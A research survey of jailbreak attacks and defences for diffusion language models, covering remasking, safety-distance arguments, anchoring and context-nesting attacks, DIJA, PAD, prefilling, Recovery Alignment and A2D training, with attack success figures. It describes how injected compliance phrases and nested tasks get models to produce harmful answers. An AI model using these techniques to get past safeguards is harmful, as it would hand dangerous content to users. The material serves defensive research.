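# Remasking and step-by-step self-correction as safety defences for diffusion language models

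## How diffusion language models write, and how their safety is measured

A diffusion language model produces text by refining a whole draft over many passes, working on many positions at once. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A diffusion model starts with a row of placeholders and replaces some of them with tokens on each pass. The method comes from image generation, where a model turns visual noise into a picture in small steps. Its main appeal is speed, because one pass can produce many tokens.

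The same design gives safety measures new ways to act. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get the harmful answer anyway. An autoregressive model's answer can be read only as it is written, but a diffusion model has a rough guess at a long stretch of the answer after a single pass, when almost every word can still change. A defence can modify the short loop that generates the text to read that guess, change the order in which words become final, push the predictions away from harmful text, or blank out a bad passage and have the model write it again.

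### From blanks to text

The common kind of diffusion language model is the masked diffusion model, whose placeholder is a special mask token, written □ below. The usual reference point is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch at 8 billion parameters. Training consists of hiding words. For each training text the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token by □ with probability $t$, and has the network predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The quantity it minimises is

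$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i=\square]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ its masked version and $L$ its length. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ limits the sum to hidden positions, so visible tokens contribute nothing to the loss. Since $t$ covers the whole range, the network practises on texts with one word missing and on texts with nearly everything missing. A nearly blank text is what it has to work from at the start of an answer.

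The decoder writes by placing $L$ masks after the prompt $p_0$ and running $N$ denoising steps. The notation here is close to that of *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreaks and defences for these models. The draft after step $n$ is $\mathcal{T}^n=(\tau_1^n,\dots,\tau_L^n)$, and $\mathcal{M}_n$ is the set of positions still masked. Step $n$ goes as follows.

1. The network reads the prompt and the current draft and gives, for every masked position at once, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder takes a candidate $\hat\tau_i^n$ at each masked position, usually the most probable token.
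2. The decoder ranks the candidates by confidence, meaning the probability that the network gave to each, and picks the set $\mathcal{I}_n$ of the $k$ most confident positions within $\mathcal{M}_{n-1}$.
3. It updates the draft:

$$\tau_i^n=\begin{cases}\hat\tau_i^n & \text{if } i\in\mathcal{I}_n\\[2pt] \square & \text{if } i\in\mathcal{M}_{n-1}\setminus\mathcal{I}_n\\[2pt] \tau_i^{n-1} & \text{if } i\notin\mathcal{M}_{n-1}\end{cases}$$

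The top line keeps a candidate, which is a committed token from then on. The middle line turns the weaker candidates back into masks. The bottom line copies the tokens committed in earlier steps.

Nie and colleagues call this low-confidence remasking. A step that lowers the masked share of the text from $t$ to $s$ remasks a fraction $s/t$ of its predictions. With evenly spaced steps, this leaves $k=L/N$ new tokens per step. The theory requires choosing at random which predictions to remask. Keeping the most confident ones is a practical trick, which they compare to the sampling tricks that sharpen the output of ordinary language models.

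As a toy example of this loop, suppose a model gets a request that is borderline for refusal and fills a six-position answer in three steps, so that $k=2$. The probabilities are invented. Bold marks the two candidates that the decoder keeps at each step, and a word without a probability was kept at an earlier step.

| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure 0.52 | **Sorry 0.91** | Sorry |
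| 2 | **I 0.81** | I | I |
| 3 | **cannot 0.57** | cannot | cannot |
| 4 | help 0.49 | **help 0.88** | help |
| 5 | with 0.44 | with 0.84 | **with 0.97** |
| 6 | that 0.38 | that 0.79 | **that 0.96** |
| Draft after the step | □ I cannot □ □ □ | Sorry I cannot help □ □ | Sorry I cannot help with that |

The candidates of step 1, read downwards, form "Sure I cannot help with that", which makes no sense. The model predicts all six in the same pass, so none depends on the others. The DiffusionGemma Team's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), on a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, also notes that predictions made in one step can clash because each depends on the old draft and not on the other new predictions. Returning candidates to masks repairs some of these clashes. For example, position 1 changes from "Sure" to "Sorry" once "cannot" is in place.

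If the confidence of "Sure" in step 1 were 0.60 instead of 0.52, the decoder would commit "Sure" and "I" and remask position 3. The obvious completion of "Sure I □ □ □ □" would then be "can help with that", so raising one probability by 0.08 would change the response from refusal to compliance.

Li and colleagues found a similar tension in a real model, LLaDA. During the first three steps of its response to jailbreak prompts, a deep layer of the network gave high probability to refusal words such as "sorry" and compliance words such as "Here" at the same time, in different positions.

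### Two meanings of "remasking"

In the loop above, remasking applies only to candidates from the current pass, never to committed tokens. This restriction follows from the training setup. The masking process only hides tokens, so any token still visible in a partly masked training text is the true one, and the exact reversal of the process keeps it with probability 1. During generation, the same rule keeps the visible tokens, even though they are the model's own guesses and some are wrong.

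The word has a second use: turning a committed token back into a mask so that the model predicts it again. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, draw the line clearly. The samplers of LLaDA and of a similar model, Dream, decide which masked positions to reveal and copy the rest, whereas what they call remasking samplers also send revealed positions back. Formally this adds one operation to the loop,

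$$\tau_i^n \leftarrow \square \quad \text{for } i\in\mathcal{R}_n,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_n$ is a set of committed positions that some detector has flagged. The detector could look for grammatical slips, wrong arithmetic or dangerous content.

Most of the published methods were first designed to improve output quality. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) present *LLaDA2.1*, a model series at 16 and 100 billion parameters. Its decoder overwrites a committed token directly when the network's top candidate for that position is a different token with a probability above a threshold. They also trained the models to make these corrections by putting random wrong tokens in the training texts and having the models recover the originals. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) keeps the model and nearly all of its decoding loop unchanged, but replaces a suspect token with a mask instead of another token. The decoder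 then doesn't need a confident replacement immediately, and later passes can fill the position together with its neighbours.

The safety literature uses "remasking" in two senses, sometimes within one paper. One half of the defence in *DiffuGuard* changes which newly predicted tokens go back to masks, and the other half reopens tokens that the decoder had already committed. When "remasking" refers to a defence in its own right, it usually has the second sense.

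The toy case also suggests that how much the decoder reopens matters as much as whether it reopens anything. Suppose it has finished "Sure I can help with that" and a detector flags position 1. If the decoder reopens only that position, the model would very likely predict "Sure" again, because the other five words are still in place.

### Blocks, and the weight of early tokens

For longer answers most decoders divide the text into blocks, stretches that they denoise as a unit from left to right. Inside a block the loop runs as before, in any order that confidence dictates. Writing $B_b$ for block $b$, the decoder generates it from

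$$p_0 \oplus B_1 \oplus \dots \oplus B_{b-1} \oplus B_b^{\,n},$$

that is, the prompt, all finished blocks, and the current block as it stands after step $n$ ($\oplus$ means "followed by"). Block sizes vary a good deal. The recommended setting for one recent LLaDA model is 32 tokens. DiffusionGemma works in blocks of 256, roughly a long paragraph, and completes each in about 12 passes on average.

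Once a block is complete, its tokens normally cannot change. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model can revise tokens in the current block but never in an earlier one. LLaDA2.1 has an optional mode that revises earlier blocks, but it slows generation somewhat. The end of a block is therefore a natural point for a defence to check for harmful text, and often the last point where correcting it takes little extra computation. Any harmful text that remains becomes fixed context for everything that follows.

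Within a block, too, tokens committed early influence the output more than those committed late. The model processes the entire current draft on every pass, so a token committed at step 2 is an input to every prediction from step 3 onwards, both to its left and to its right. An autoregressive model's first words also shape the rest, but it always starts with the first word of the answer, while a diffusion model can commit any word in the block first.

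Li and colleagues call the effect denoising-path dependence, and they measured it on the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B by forcing tokens into the draft. Fixing the opening words as "Sure, here's" on plainly harmful requests raised the share of harmful answers by 76.9 percentage points. Fixing the first word as "Sorry" on disguised jailbreak prompts lowered it by 24.3 points. The two figures come from different sets of prompts, so they are not directly comparable. Another experiment better isolated the effect of timing by forcing "Sorry" into the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of a 64-step generation. The earlier the insertion, the fewer harmful answers the model produced, and an early insertion cut the rate by about 22.6 points more than one midway. Evidently, the rest of the draft has largely determined the answer by the middle of a generation, so changing the first word then has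 little effect.

### The models under test and the models in use

Most of the safety research uses four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned version of LLaDA-8B, the model described above, was trained on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, without the reinforcement learning commonly used to align models with human preferences. Its successor, LLaDA-1.5, is the same size and was trained further on preference data. Dream-7B started from the weights of an existing autoregressive model, and MMaDA handles images as well as text. Anyone can download these models and read or alter their hidden states, the vectors that represent each position inside the network. Many of the defences need this access.

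Diffusion language models are now in commercial use, mainly where responses must be fast. Inception, a company founded by researchers from Stanford, UCLA and Cornell, launched Mercury 2 in February 2026 for agents, voice, search and coding. According to its chief executive, Ermon, in *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, OpenCall runs its phone agents on Mercury, and Augment Code uses it to condense long coding sessions. Mercury 3 followed on 19 October (Hiner, 2026, *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*). Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* gives the model's speed as 1,068 tokens per second and lists customer support, tutoring and web navigation among its early uses. Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026 as an open, experimental model, but O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, still recommend the ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most. The LLaDA line now extends to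 agents that use tools. inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash* is an open model of 100 billion parameters that can insert and delete tokens while it decodes.

These systems differ from the test models. Mercury's weights are closed, so only Inception can install a defence that reads hidden states. DiffusionGemma has no mask token. Its blocks start as random words, and any token in the current block can change at any step. A result on LLaDA-8B may carry over to either system, but this needs to be tested.

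### Attack success, judges and over-refusal

The standard measure of safety is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a set of $J$ attack prompts with answers $\mathcal{T}_1,\dots,\mathcal{T}_J$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Judge}(\mathcal{T}_j)=\text{harmful}\right].$$

A defence aims to bring it down. Everything hangs on the judge, and on the prompts.

The simplest judge is a list of common refusal phrases, which counts an attack as successful when the answer contains none of them. This method also counts gibberish and harmless changes of subject as successes, so most studies have another language model read and label the answer. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports ASRs from both methods, along with a harm score for which OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 (a refusal or harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and only a 5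 counts as a jailbreak. Different judges can label the same answers differently, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends just as much on the choice of prompts. AdvBench, a widely used collection, consists of openly harmful requests, and LLaDA refuses many of them without an added defence. WildJailbreak disguises its harmful requests, and LLaDA does much worse on these. An average over several attacks depends on the mix, so two papers that both report "average ASR" may have averaged over quite different sets of attacks.

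A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything. A decoder that always committed "Sorry" to the first position and let the model continue from there might score very well on attack prompts but be useless for ordinary requests. The over-refusal rate measures this problem as the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses. The most useful test prompts are harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

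Many studies report perplexity as a measure of text quality. It measures how improbable the answer is according to a separate language model, and Li and colleagues use LLaMA-2-7B, an older autoregressive model, to calculate it. Lower values mean more fluent text, but a fluent wrong answer scores as well as a fluent right one, so correctness has to be measured separately with tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

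Older attacks such as GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, built for autoregressive models, search for a wording of the prompt that gets past a model's training. Two newer jailbreaks target diffusion models and have become standard tests of the defences. DIJA, from Wen and colleagues, puts blanks inside the prompt for the model to fill, while PAD places guiding text at several points of the answer. Both exploit the last line of the update rule, because the decoder copies text that is already in place, whoever put it there. Li and colleagues point out that DIJA requires control over the token sequence that enters the model. Anyone running open weights has that control, but a customer of a hosted service may not.

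The simplest defence in the comparisons is the self-reminder, which adds a written safety instruction to the prompt and leaves the decoding loop unchanged. Wen and colleagues count such reminders among the defences developed mainly for autoregressive models. A self-reminder makes the prompt slightly longer but needs no access to hidden states and no extra denoising steps, so a defence that rewrites the decoder should at least outperform it.

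## Whether the model corrects unsafe text on its own

In the toy example, returning weak predictions to masks turned an opening "Sure" into "Sorry" without any added defence. If real models did this reliably with harmful text, they would need little further protection. One group of researchers found that many jailbreaks weaken as denoising goes on, but several others found that a few unsafe words at the start can determine the whole answer.

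### The case for self-correction

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, argue that diffusion models have a built-in "safety blessing". In their tests, the GCG attack succeeded against LLaDA-1.5 on 16% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. An earlier study put the figure for Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model of similar size, at about 50%. In LLaDA-1.5's intermediate drafts, words such as "Sure" often appeared early and gave way to a refusal later.

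To describe this, they define a safety distance. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of safe texts. In the notation used above, the distance after step $n$ is

$$D_n = 1-\Pr[\mathcal{T}^n\in\mathcal{S}],$$

so 0 means that the draft is certain to be safe and 1 that it is certain not to be. They then assume that every step shrinks this distance by some factor:

$$D_n\le \alpha_n D_{n-1},\qquad 0\le\alpha_n<1.$$

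Their proposition follows. If an attack disturbs the draft at step $m$ and leaves the distance at no more than $\delta$, then the finished answer satisfies

$$D_N \le \delta\prod_{n=m+1}^{N}\alpha_n .$$

Suppose an attack raises the distance to 0.9 and each later step multiplies it by 0.95. The final distance is then at most 0.17 if 32 steps remain and at most 0.60 if 8 remain. On this account, an early disturbance does the least damage because the most steps remain to undo it.

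The proof applies the assumption once per step, so the whole argument depends on it. He and colleagues justify the assumption by analogy, without deriving it from how a masked model decodes. They argue that denoising moves a draft towards the kind of data the model learned from, and that safety training should have made refusals part of that data. The assumption is also slightly too weak for their conclusion that enough steps make an attack's influence negligible, because if the per-step factors approach 1, their product can stay well above zero.

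The analysis defines $\mathcal{S}$ as the set of texts made up entirely of words from a safe dictionary. A more basic difficulty is that committed tokens stay fixed, and later steps can improve only the positions that are still masked. A draft with one committed word outside the dictionary therefore can't get back into $\mathcal{S}$, however many steps remain.

Their measurement is looser than the definition. At each step they drew several samples from the model and counted a sample as safe if it contained any of 28 phrases. The list includes "Sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "Hello!". By this measure, the average distance over the 100 requests fell steadily under GCG. However, an answer that called the request illegal and then fulfilled it would count as safe. The list also counts some safe answers as unsafe. When PAIR attacked LLaDA, 66% of the answers contained none of the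 phrases, but GPT-4o judged only 18% of the attacks successful. The falling distance shows that the listed phrases become more common in what the model is about to write, but this doesn't establish that the model corrects unsafe text.

Harmful requests placed inside another task are a clear exception to the blessing. On LLaDA, PAIR and another automated attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 18% and 12% of the JailbreakBench requests. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and then places it inside another task, succeeded on 63%, but on only 9% with the rewriting alone. He and colleagues therefore tested the second step separately. In this attack, which they call context nesting, the harmful request becomes the subject of an unfinished table, program or story that the model has to complete. It succeeded on 86% of the requests with LLaDA, 87% with LLaDA-1.5 and 33% with Dream. It also worked on 5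 of 10 requests put to Gemini Diffusion, a closed Google model that they had to test by hand.

Their explanation of the exception is less convincing than the result. They estimated each $\alpha_n$ by dividing the distance at one step by the distance at the step before, then multiplied the estimates together. The product was close to 1 for the nesting attacks and well below 1 for the others. But the intermediate distances cancel, leaving $D_N/D_0$, so a value near 1 shows only that the distance ended about where it began. The curves are not fully consistent either. For LLaDA, they report a clear fall in the distance under ReNeLLM, yet 97% of the final answers to that attack contained none of the listed phrases.

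They also suggest that the model prioritises completing the outer task, which seems a more useful explanation. A refusal is out of place in a half-finished table, so if each denoising step makes the draft more coherent, in this case it also makes the draft more compliant with the request.

### The case for persistence

The injection experiments of Li and colleagues, described above, conflict with the proposition of He and colleagues, under which early disturbances should be the easiest to undo. A few words forced into LLaDA's draft at the start changed its ASR sharply, and "Sorry" helped less the later it was inserted. The 24.3-point drop that Li and colleagues report for an early "Sorry" is larger than the 23.95% ASR that they report for undefended LLaDA on disguised requests from the same collection. It may therefore be a relative reduction, or the experiment may have started from a higher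 rate, but the direction of the effect is clear in either case.

In those experiments the forced words came early in the process and also stood first in the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated timing from position by placing a phrase in the draft before denoising began and varying where it sat in a 128-token answer. Without the phrase, the instruction-tuned LLaDA gave unsafe answers to 1.29% of a set of harmful requests. This rose to 93.93% with "Sure, here are the following steps:" at the start of the answer, 51.12% with it a quarter of the way in, and 29.71% with it three quarters of the way in. Dream went from 1.92% to 74.12% with the phrase at the start, but only to 5.11% with it halfway through. So timing matters even when the phrase is not at the start of the answer, though Dream nearly always recovered when it was in the middle.

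The same intervention can also make answers safer. The base version of LLaDA, which has no instruction tuning, gave unsafe answers 86.26% of the time, and a refusal phrase at the start cut this to 7.67%. Wang and colleagues also had the decoder commit a single refusal word at a chosen step if that word was already the model's top candidate somewhere in the draft. Most of the benefit was gone after step 8 for the base models, and it faded by about steps 16 to 32 for the instruction-tuned ones.

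In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) varied the amount of harmful text in the draft. Their "anchoring attack" replaces the model's whole prediction at one step with a harmful answer that another model wrote in advance. The decoder then keeps its usual share of that answer, masks the rest and continues as normal. With 128 tokens and 128 steps, an attack at step 1 leaves one harmful token in the draft, and an attack at step 16 leaves about sixteen. LLaDA's ASR on the JailbreakBench requests was 2.0% without the attack, 17.3% with it at step 1, 44.0% at step 4, 68.7% at step 8 and 88.7% at step 16. The model therefore usually still gave a safe answer after one harmful token, but rarely after about sixteen.

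Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, followed individual tokens in the first block of LLaDA's answers. They scored each token by how closely its hidden state aligned with a "harmful direction", and treated it as risky if its score was above a threshold for benign text when the model committed it. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of the risky tokens were still above the threshold 32 steps later, and 72% after 96 steps. In failed jailbreaks, the shares were 64% and 60%.

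These figures measure how often the hidden state at a risky token's position stayed risky, not the share of harmful words that the decoder kept. The standard decoder keeps every committed word, but the network recomputes the hidden state at that position on every pass as the surrounding text fills in. Most risky tokens stayed risky even in answers that ended safely, so a persistent signal does not by itself make the answer harmful. The signal may partly reflect the topic, since a refusal to discuss weapons is still about weapons. The gap between successful and failed jailbreaks, 16 points and then 12, is better evidence of a link with the outcome than the 80% is.

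### Guesses can change, commitments cannot

Much of the conflict comes from a difference in the experiments. The GCG and PAIR attacks change only the prompt, so the model can still revise its prediction at every masked position. The injection experiments place tokens in positions that the decoder will not change. A "Sure" in an early draft may be either a candidate that later goes back to a mask or a token that the decoder has committed.

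The two sides even make opposite mathematical assumptions. He and colleagues assume that unsafe text becomes less likely with every step. Yamabe and Sakuma assume that a harmful answer $r$ is at least as likely after part of it has entered the draft as it was at the start:

$$\log \pi_\theta(r \mid q, r_n)\;\ge\;\log \pi_\theta(r \mid q, r_0),$$

where $q$ is the request, $r_0$ the blank draft, $r_n$ the draft after step $n$, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the network gives to the whole answer in one pass. Both can hold. The first concerns the drafts that a model produces when left to itself, most of which were heading for a refusal in the GCG test. The second concerns drafts that already contain pieces of a harmful answer.

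The strength of the attack also explains part of the gap. GCG relies on estimating how a change in the prompt affects the probability of a harmful answer, which is difficult in a diffusion model because the answer can arise along an enormous number of paths. Yamabe and Sakuma used the assumption above to derive a lower bound on this probability that depends only on the first step. Their "First-Step GCG", which optimises this bound, succeeded on 49.5% of the JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA-1.5. A version that estimated the whole process by sampling succeeded on 12.5% and took about twenty times as long. A poorly adapted attack therefore seems to be a major reason why He and colleagues measured only 16% on the same model. They also forced the model to decode strictly from left to right, the setting GCG was designed for, which removes one of the main differences between diffusion and autoregressive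 models.

Results for ordinary prompt attacks also vary between studies. He and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against LLaDA on 18% of JailbreakBench requests, while Yamabe and Sakuma found that it succeeded on 44.3%. Both used GPT-4o as the judge. Any built-in resistance evidently depends a lot on how the attack and the decoder are set up.

A finding by Wang and colleagues may connect these results. Refusal words appeared among LLaDA's predictions in 98% of the runs that ended in an unsafe answer, but the decoder committed them in only 4.1%. In runs that ended safely, they always appeared, and the decoder committed them in 98%. In the unsafe runs, the refusal predictions were weaker and faded sooner, and the decoder filled the positions with other words first. Together, these results most likely mean that diffusion models do revise unsafe guesses, often enough to defeat a weak attack,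 but that their chance of recovery drops quickly with each unsafe token the decoder commits.

### Correctors built for accuracy

An obvious remedy is to let the decoder change committed tokens. Several methods already do this to fix ordinary mistakes, and they might also remove harmful text.

The simplest reopens tokens at random. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) introduced this sampler, ReMDM, which works with an already trained model. Take a step that should lower the masked share of the text from $t$ to $s$. ReMDM turns each committed token back into a mask with probability $\sigma$. To stay on schedule it must fill more of the existing masks, and it fills each with probability

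$$\frac{t-s+\sigma(1-t)}{t}$$

instead of the usual $(t-s)/t$. If half the text is masked, the target is 40% and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the decoder reopens 5% of all positions and fills 15%. Some variants are more likely to reopen tokens that had low confidence when the decoder committed them.

PRISM, from *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (2025), learns which tokens to reopen. The training procedure hides words in a real text, lets the model fill some of them in, and teaches a small added component to predict whether each filled-in word matches the original. The score it learns for the token $\tau_i$ at position $i$ approximates

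$$g_i=\Pr\left[x_0^i=\tau_i \mid p_0,\ \mathcal{T}\text{ with position } i\text{ masked}\right],$$

the probability of that word given the prompt and everything else in the draft. During generation the decoder reopens the tokens with the lowest scores.

The two correctors for LLaDA2.1 described earlier, the built-in overwriting and the token-to-mask refinement of *Targeted Remasking*, also rely on the model's own predictions.

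Models trained with uniform noise, such as DiffusionGemma, don't use masks. Training replaces words with random ones from the vocabulary, so nothing marks a word as corrupted and the network has to assess every position using the others. A masked model leaves text that an attacker places in the current block unchanged, but DiffusionGemma could revise it unless the attacker could put it back after every step.

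All of these methods apart from purely random reopening look for words that do not fit, and every one of them chooses the replacement by fit. The trouble is that a harmful word fits a harmful draft. Consider a model that has to fill two positions in reply to a dangerous request, with these invented probabilities for the four combinations:

| | "can" | "cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
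| "Sorry" | 0.01 | 0.88 |

When the model starts from a blank draft, it is very likely to refuse. But suppose an attack has produced "Sure … can". Given "can", the probability of "Sure" is 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91, and the same holds for "can" given "Sure". A fit score would therefore pass both words. If the decoder remasked one of them at random, the model would write the same word back about nine times out of ten. To return to a refusal, the decoder would have to remask both words together or pass through a combination to which the model assigns very low probability.

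As more harmful text accumulates, each harmful word fits its context better. In a page of dangerous instructions, the word that fits worst might be a stray "Sorry", which a corrector could then remove. Training the corrector on random errors doesn't obviously help, because fluent instructions don't resemble random words.

This argument is based on how the scores work, and an experiment could overturn it. Even if it holds, an accuracy corrector might offer some protection in the first few steps, while the prompt still outweighs the draft. Before "can" is in place, "Sure" has a probability of only 0.11, so a fit score could catch it.

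### Training the model to recover

Ordinary safety training starts every answer from a blank draft. Yamabe and Sakuma point out that a model trained this way may still produce a harmful answer when the draft already contains pieces of it. Their method, Recovery Alignment, therefore trains the model on such drafts.

1. The procedure takes a harmful request $q$ and a harmful answer $r$ from BeaverTails, a public dataset. It puts the answer into the draft and masks all of it except the share that the decoder would have committed by step $m$.
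2. The model completes the draft $r_m$ from there, and a separate reward model scores the finished answer $r_N$ for safety and usefulness.
3. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The training maximises the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,r)}\left[R(q,r_N)\right],\qquad r_N\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,r_m).$$

Drafts from later steps contain more harmful text and are harder to correct, so the procedure raises $m$ steadily over the 2,500 training steps. This schedule worked better than picking $m$ at random or fixing it at its maximum. When the maximum was too high, the model learned to write meaningless text.

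Yamabe and Sakuma compared their trained model with the original LLaDA and with a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but always from a blank draft. The figures are ASRs in per cent on the JailbreakBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | Original LLaDA | Trained from blank drafts | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Anchoring, step 1 | 17.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
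| Anchoring, step 16 | 88.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| Anchoring, step 32 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
| PAD | 67.3 | 40.7 | 1.0 |
| DIJA | 92.0 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| First-Step GCG | 58.0 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

The middle column shows that the contaminated drafts matter, since reinforcement learning alone has little effect on DIJA or the later anchoring attacks. Training on these drafts also helps against PAIR, which injects no tokens. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that this is because any harmful answer must pass through drafts containing some harmful tokens, which gives the trained model more chances to detect them.

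Recovery Alignment is weakest against ReNeLLM, whose nested tasks defeat it nearly as often as they defeat the model trained from blank drafts. This fits the earlier finding that these attacks never trigger the pull towards refusal. Recovery Alignment also leaves the decoder unchanged, so the model cannot remove harmful tokens and has to write around them. By step 32 about a quarter of the answer is harmful text, and Yamabe and Sakuma consider a coherent safe completion practically impossible with that much already fixed. The method was less effective on MMaDA, where DIJA still succeeded 70.0% of the time.

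LLaDA appears to lose little ability overall. Its average over eleven benchmarks went from 52.2% to 52.6%, although its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and coding, not whether the model now refuses more harmless requests.

### Training the model to stop

Writing a safe sentence around fixed harmful words is hard, but ending the text is much easier. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position whenever the context is harmful.

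They first made a comparison much like the one in the persistence results, between the predictions of two safety-trained LLaDA models and those of the base model as the base model's harmful answers gradually filled the draft. The predictions differed strongly in the first steps and then quickly converged, whether the decoder filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random. Safety training had changed how the models began an answer but had little effect once harmful text was in place.

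A2D changes only the training targets. The procedure masks a random share of each answer, as in ordinary training, and sets the target for each masked position $i$ to

$$y_i^{*}=\begin{cases}\text{end of text} & \text{if the answer is harmful}\\ y_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y_i$ is the original word. If a sentence from a harmful guide has three gaps, the model learns to put the end-of-text token in all three. The second line covers harmless answers and proper refusals, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour. Because the masked share varies over the whole range, the model practises at every stage of denoising. The training set has 30,000 examples from BeaverTails.

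The choice of token matters. The model already pads short answers with the end-of-text token, so it has learned to write long runs of it. Jeung and colleagues also tried a common word, a rare word and a token new to the model. All three gave some protection, but the model then scored between 55.3% and 60.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.2% with the end-of-text token.

The table gives ASRs in per cent on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the answer.

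| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA with A2D | Dream | Dream with A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 14.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 77.5 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5 | 16.7 | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| Prefilling | 69.6 | 1.9 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| DIJA | 82.9 | 1.3 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

When LLaDA was trained on written refusals with the same dataset, DIJA still succeeded 79.6% of the time, so A2D's gain comes from the new targets and not from extra safety data. A2D also remained effective when Jeung and colleagues changed the decoding order, and when they gave the model a harmful answer with only one sentence missing. On the JailbreakBench requests, DIJA succeeded 1.3% of the time against A2D on LLaDA, compared with 35.7% against Recovery Alignment in the other study. The two teams ran separate tests, but a difference that large probably reflects A2D's easier task, since the model only has to leave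 the gaps empty. None of the attacks in the table is designed to keep the end-of-text probability low, which an attacker who knew about the defence might try to do.

The end-of-text probability can also be used to detect harmful text. In one example, a prompt wrapped a smuggling request in a fantasy story and demanded a compliant opening sentence. The model wrote that sentence and then only end-of-text tokens, whose probability had jumped as the text turned harmful. With openly harmful requests, the probability is high from the start, so the decoder can stop before it commits any tokens. It halts if the end-of-text probability at the leftmost masked position exceeds a threshold in the first step. Later positions would be misleading because a short harmless answer such as "okay" also fills them with end-of-text tokens.

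On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals of 520 openly harmful requests 6 times faster. It wrongly stopped 1.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster, with somewhat more wrong refusals. Defences rarely save computing time, and this one does so only when the model refuses a request.

Without the early-stopping rule, A2D refused none of the XSTest prompts. A harder test used the 70 longest harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a similar collection. The share that LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, or about six prompts, while the share that LLaDA-1.5 answered rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. With so few prompts, neither change is strong evidence about over-refusal in general. Average scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed within about 2.5 points of the original LLaDA's. Users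 may notice the form of the refusals more, because a model that stops in this way can leave a blank or broken-off answer with no explanation.

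## Changing which tokens are fixed first

Recovery Alignment and A2D both retrain the model. Someone who runs an open model but can't retrain it can still change its decoder. The change that takes the least compute is to the rule that selects which candidate tokens to fix, because it needs no extra passes through the network. Two published defences change this rule in opposite ways. DiffuGuard adds randomness to the ranking, so that the most confident tokens are no longer always fixed first. Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC) fixes refusal tokens before the ordinary rule would choose them.

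### How confidence can favour compliance

Low-confidence remasking compares candidate tokens across positions. Suppose that, after a jailbreak prompt, the model's most probable word is "Sure" at position 1, with a confidence of 0.95, and "cannot" at position 3, with a confidence of 0.70. If the decoder commits one token per step, it keeps "Sure" and remasks "cannot". On the next pass, "can" may well become more probable than "cannot", as in the earlier toy example, and the refusal would then be lost even though "cannot" was initially the most probable word at its position.

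Li and colleagues base this account on the conflict between refusal and compliance words that they saw inside LLaDA. This is weak evidence because it comes from five prompts and from layer 27 of the network. By the output layer, which is the only one the decoder reads, the predictions had already begun to lean one way. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence. They found refusal words in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe runs, and counted a word only if it was the top candidate at one of the first 16 positions. But their list of refusal words for LLaDA includes "but", "information" and "provide", so the true share is probably lower.

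When someone asks openly for something dangerous, the refusal is usually the most confident candidate, so the standard rule's preference for confident words protects it. The same preference favours harmful output when a disguised request makes compliance slightly more confident than refusal. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning tasks, where relying on confidence can favour premature shortcuts that ignore how one step depends on another. The other decoding orders tested in that paper did not always restore accuracy.

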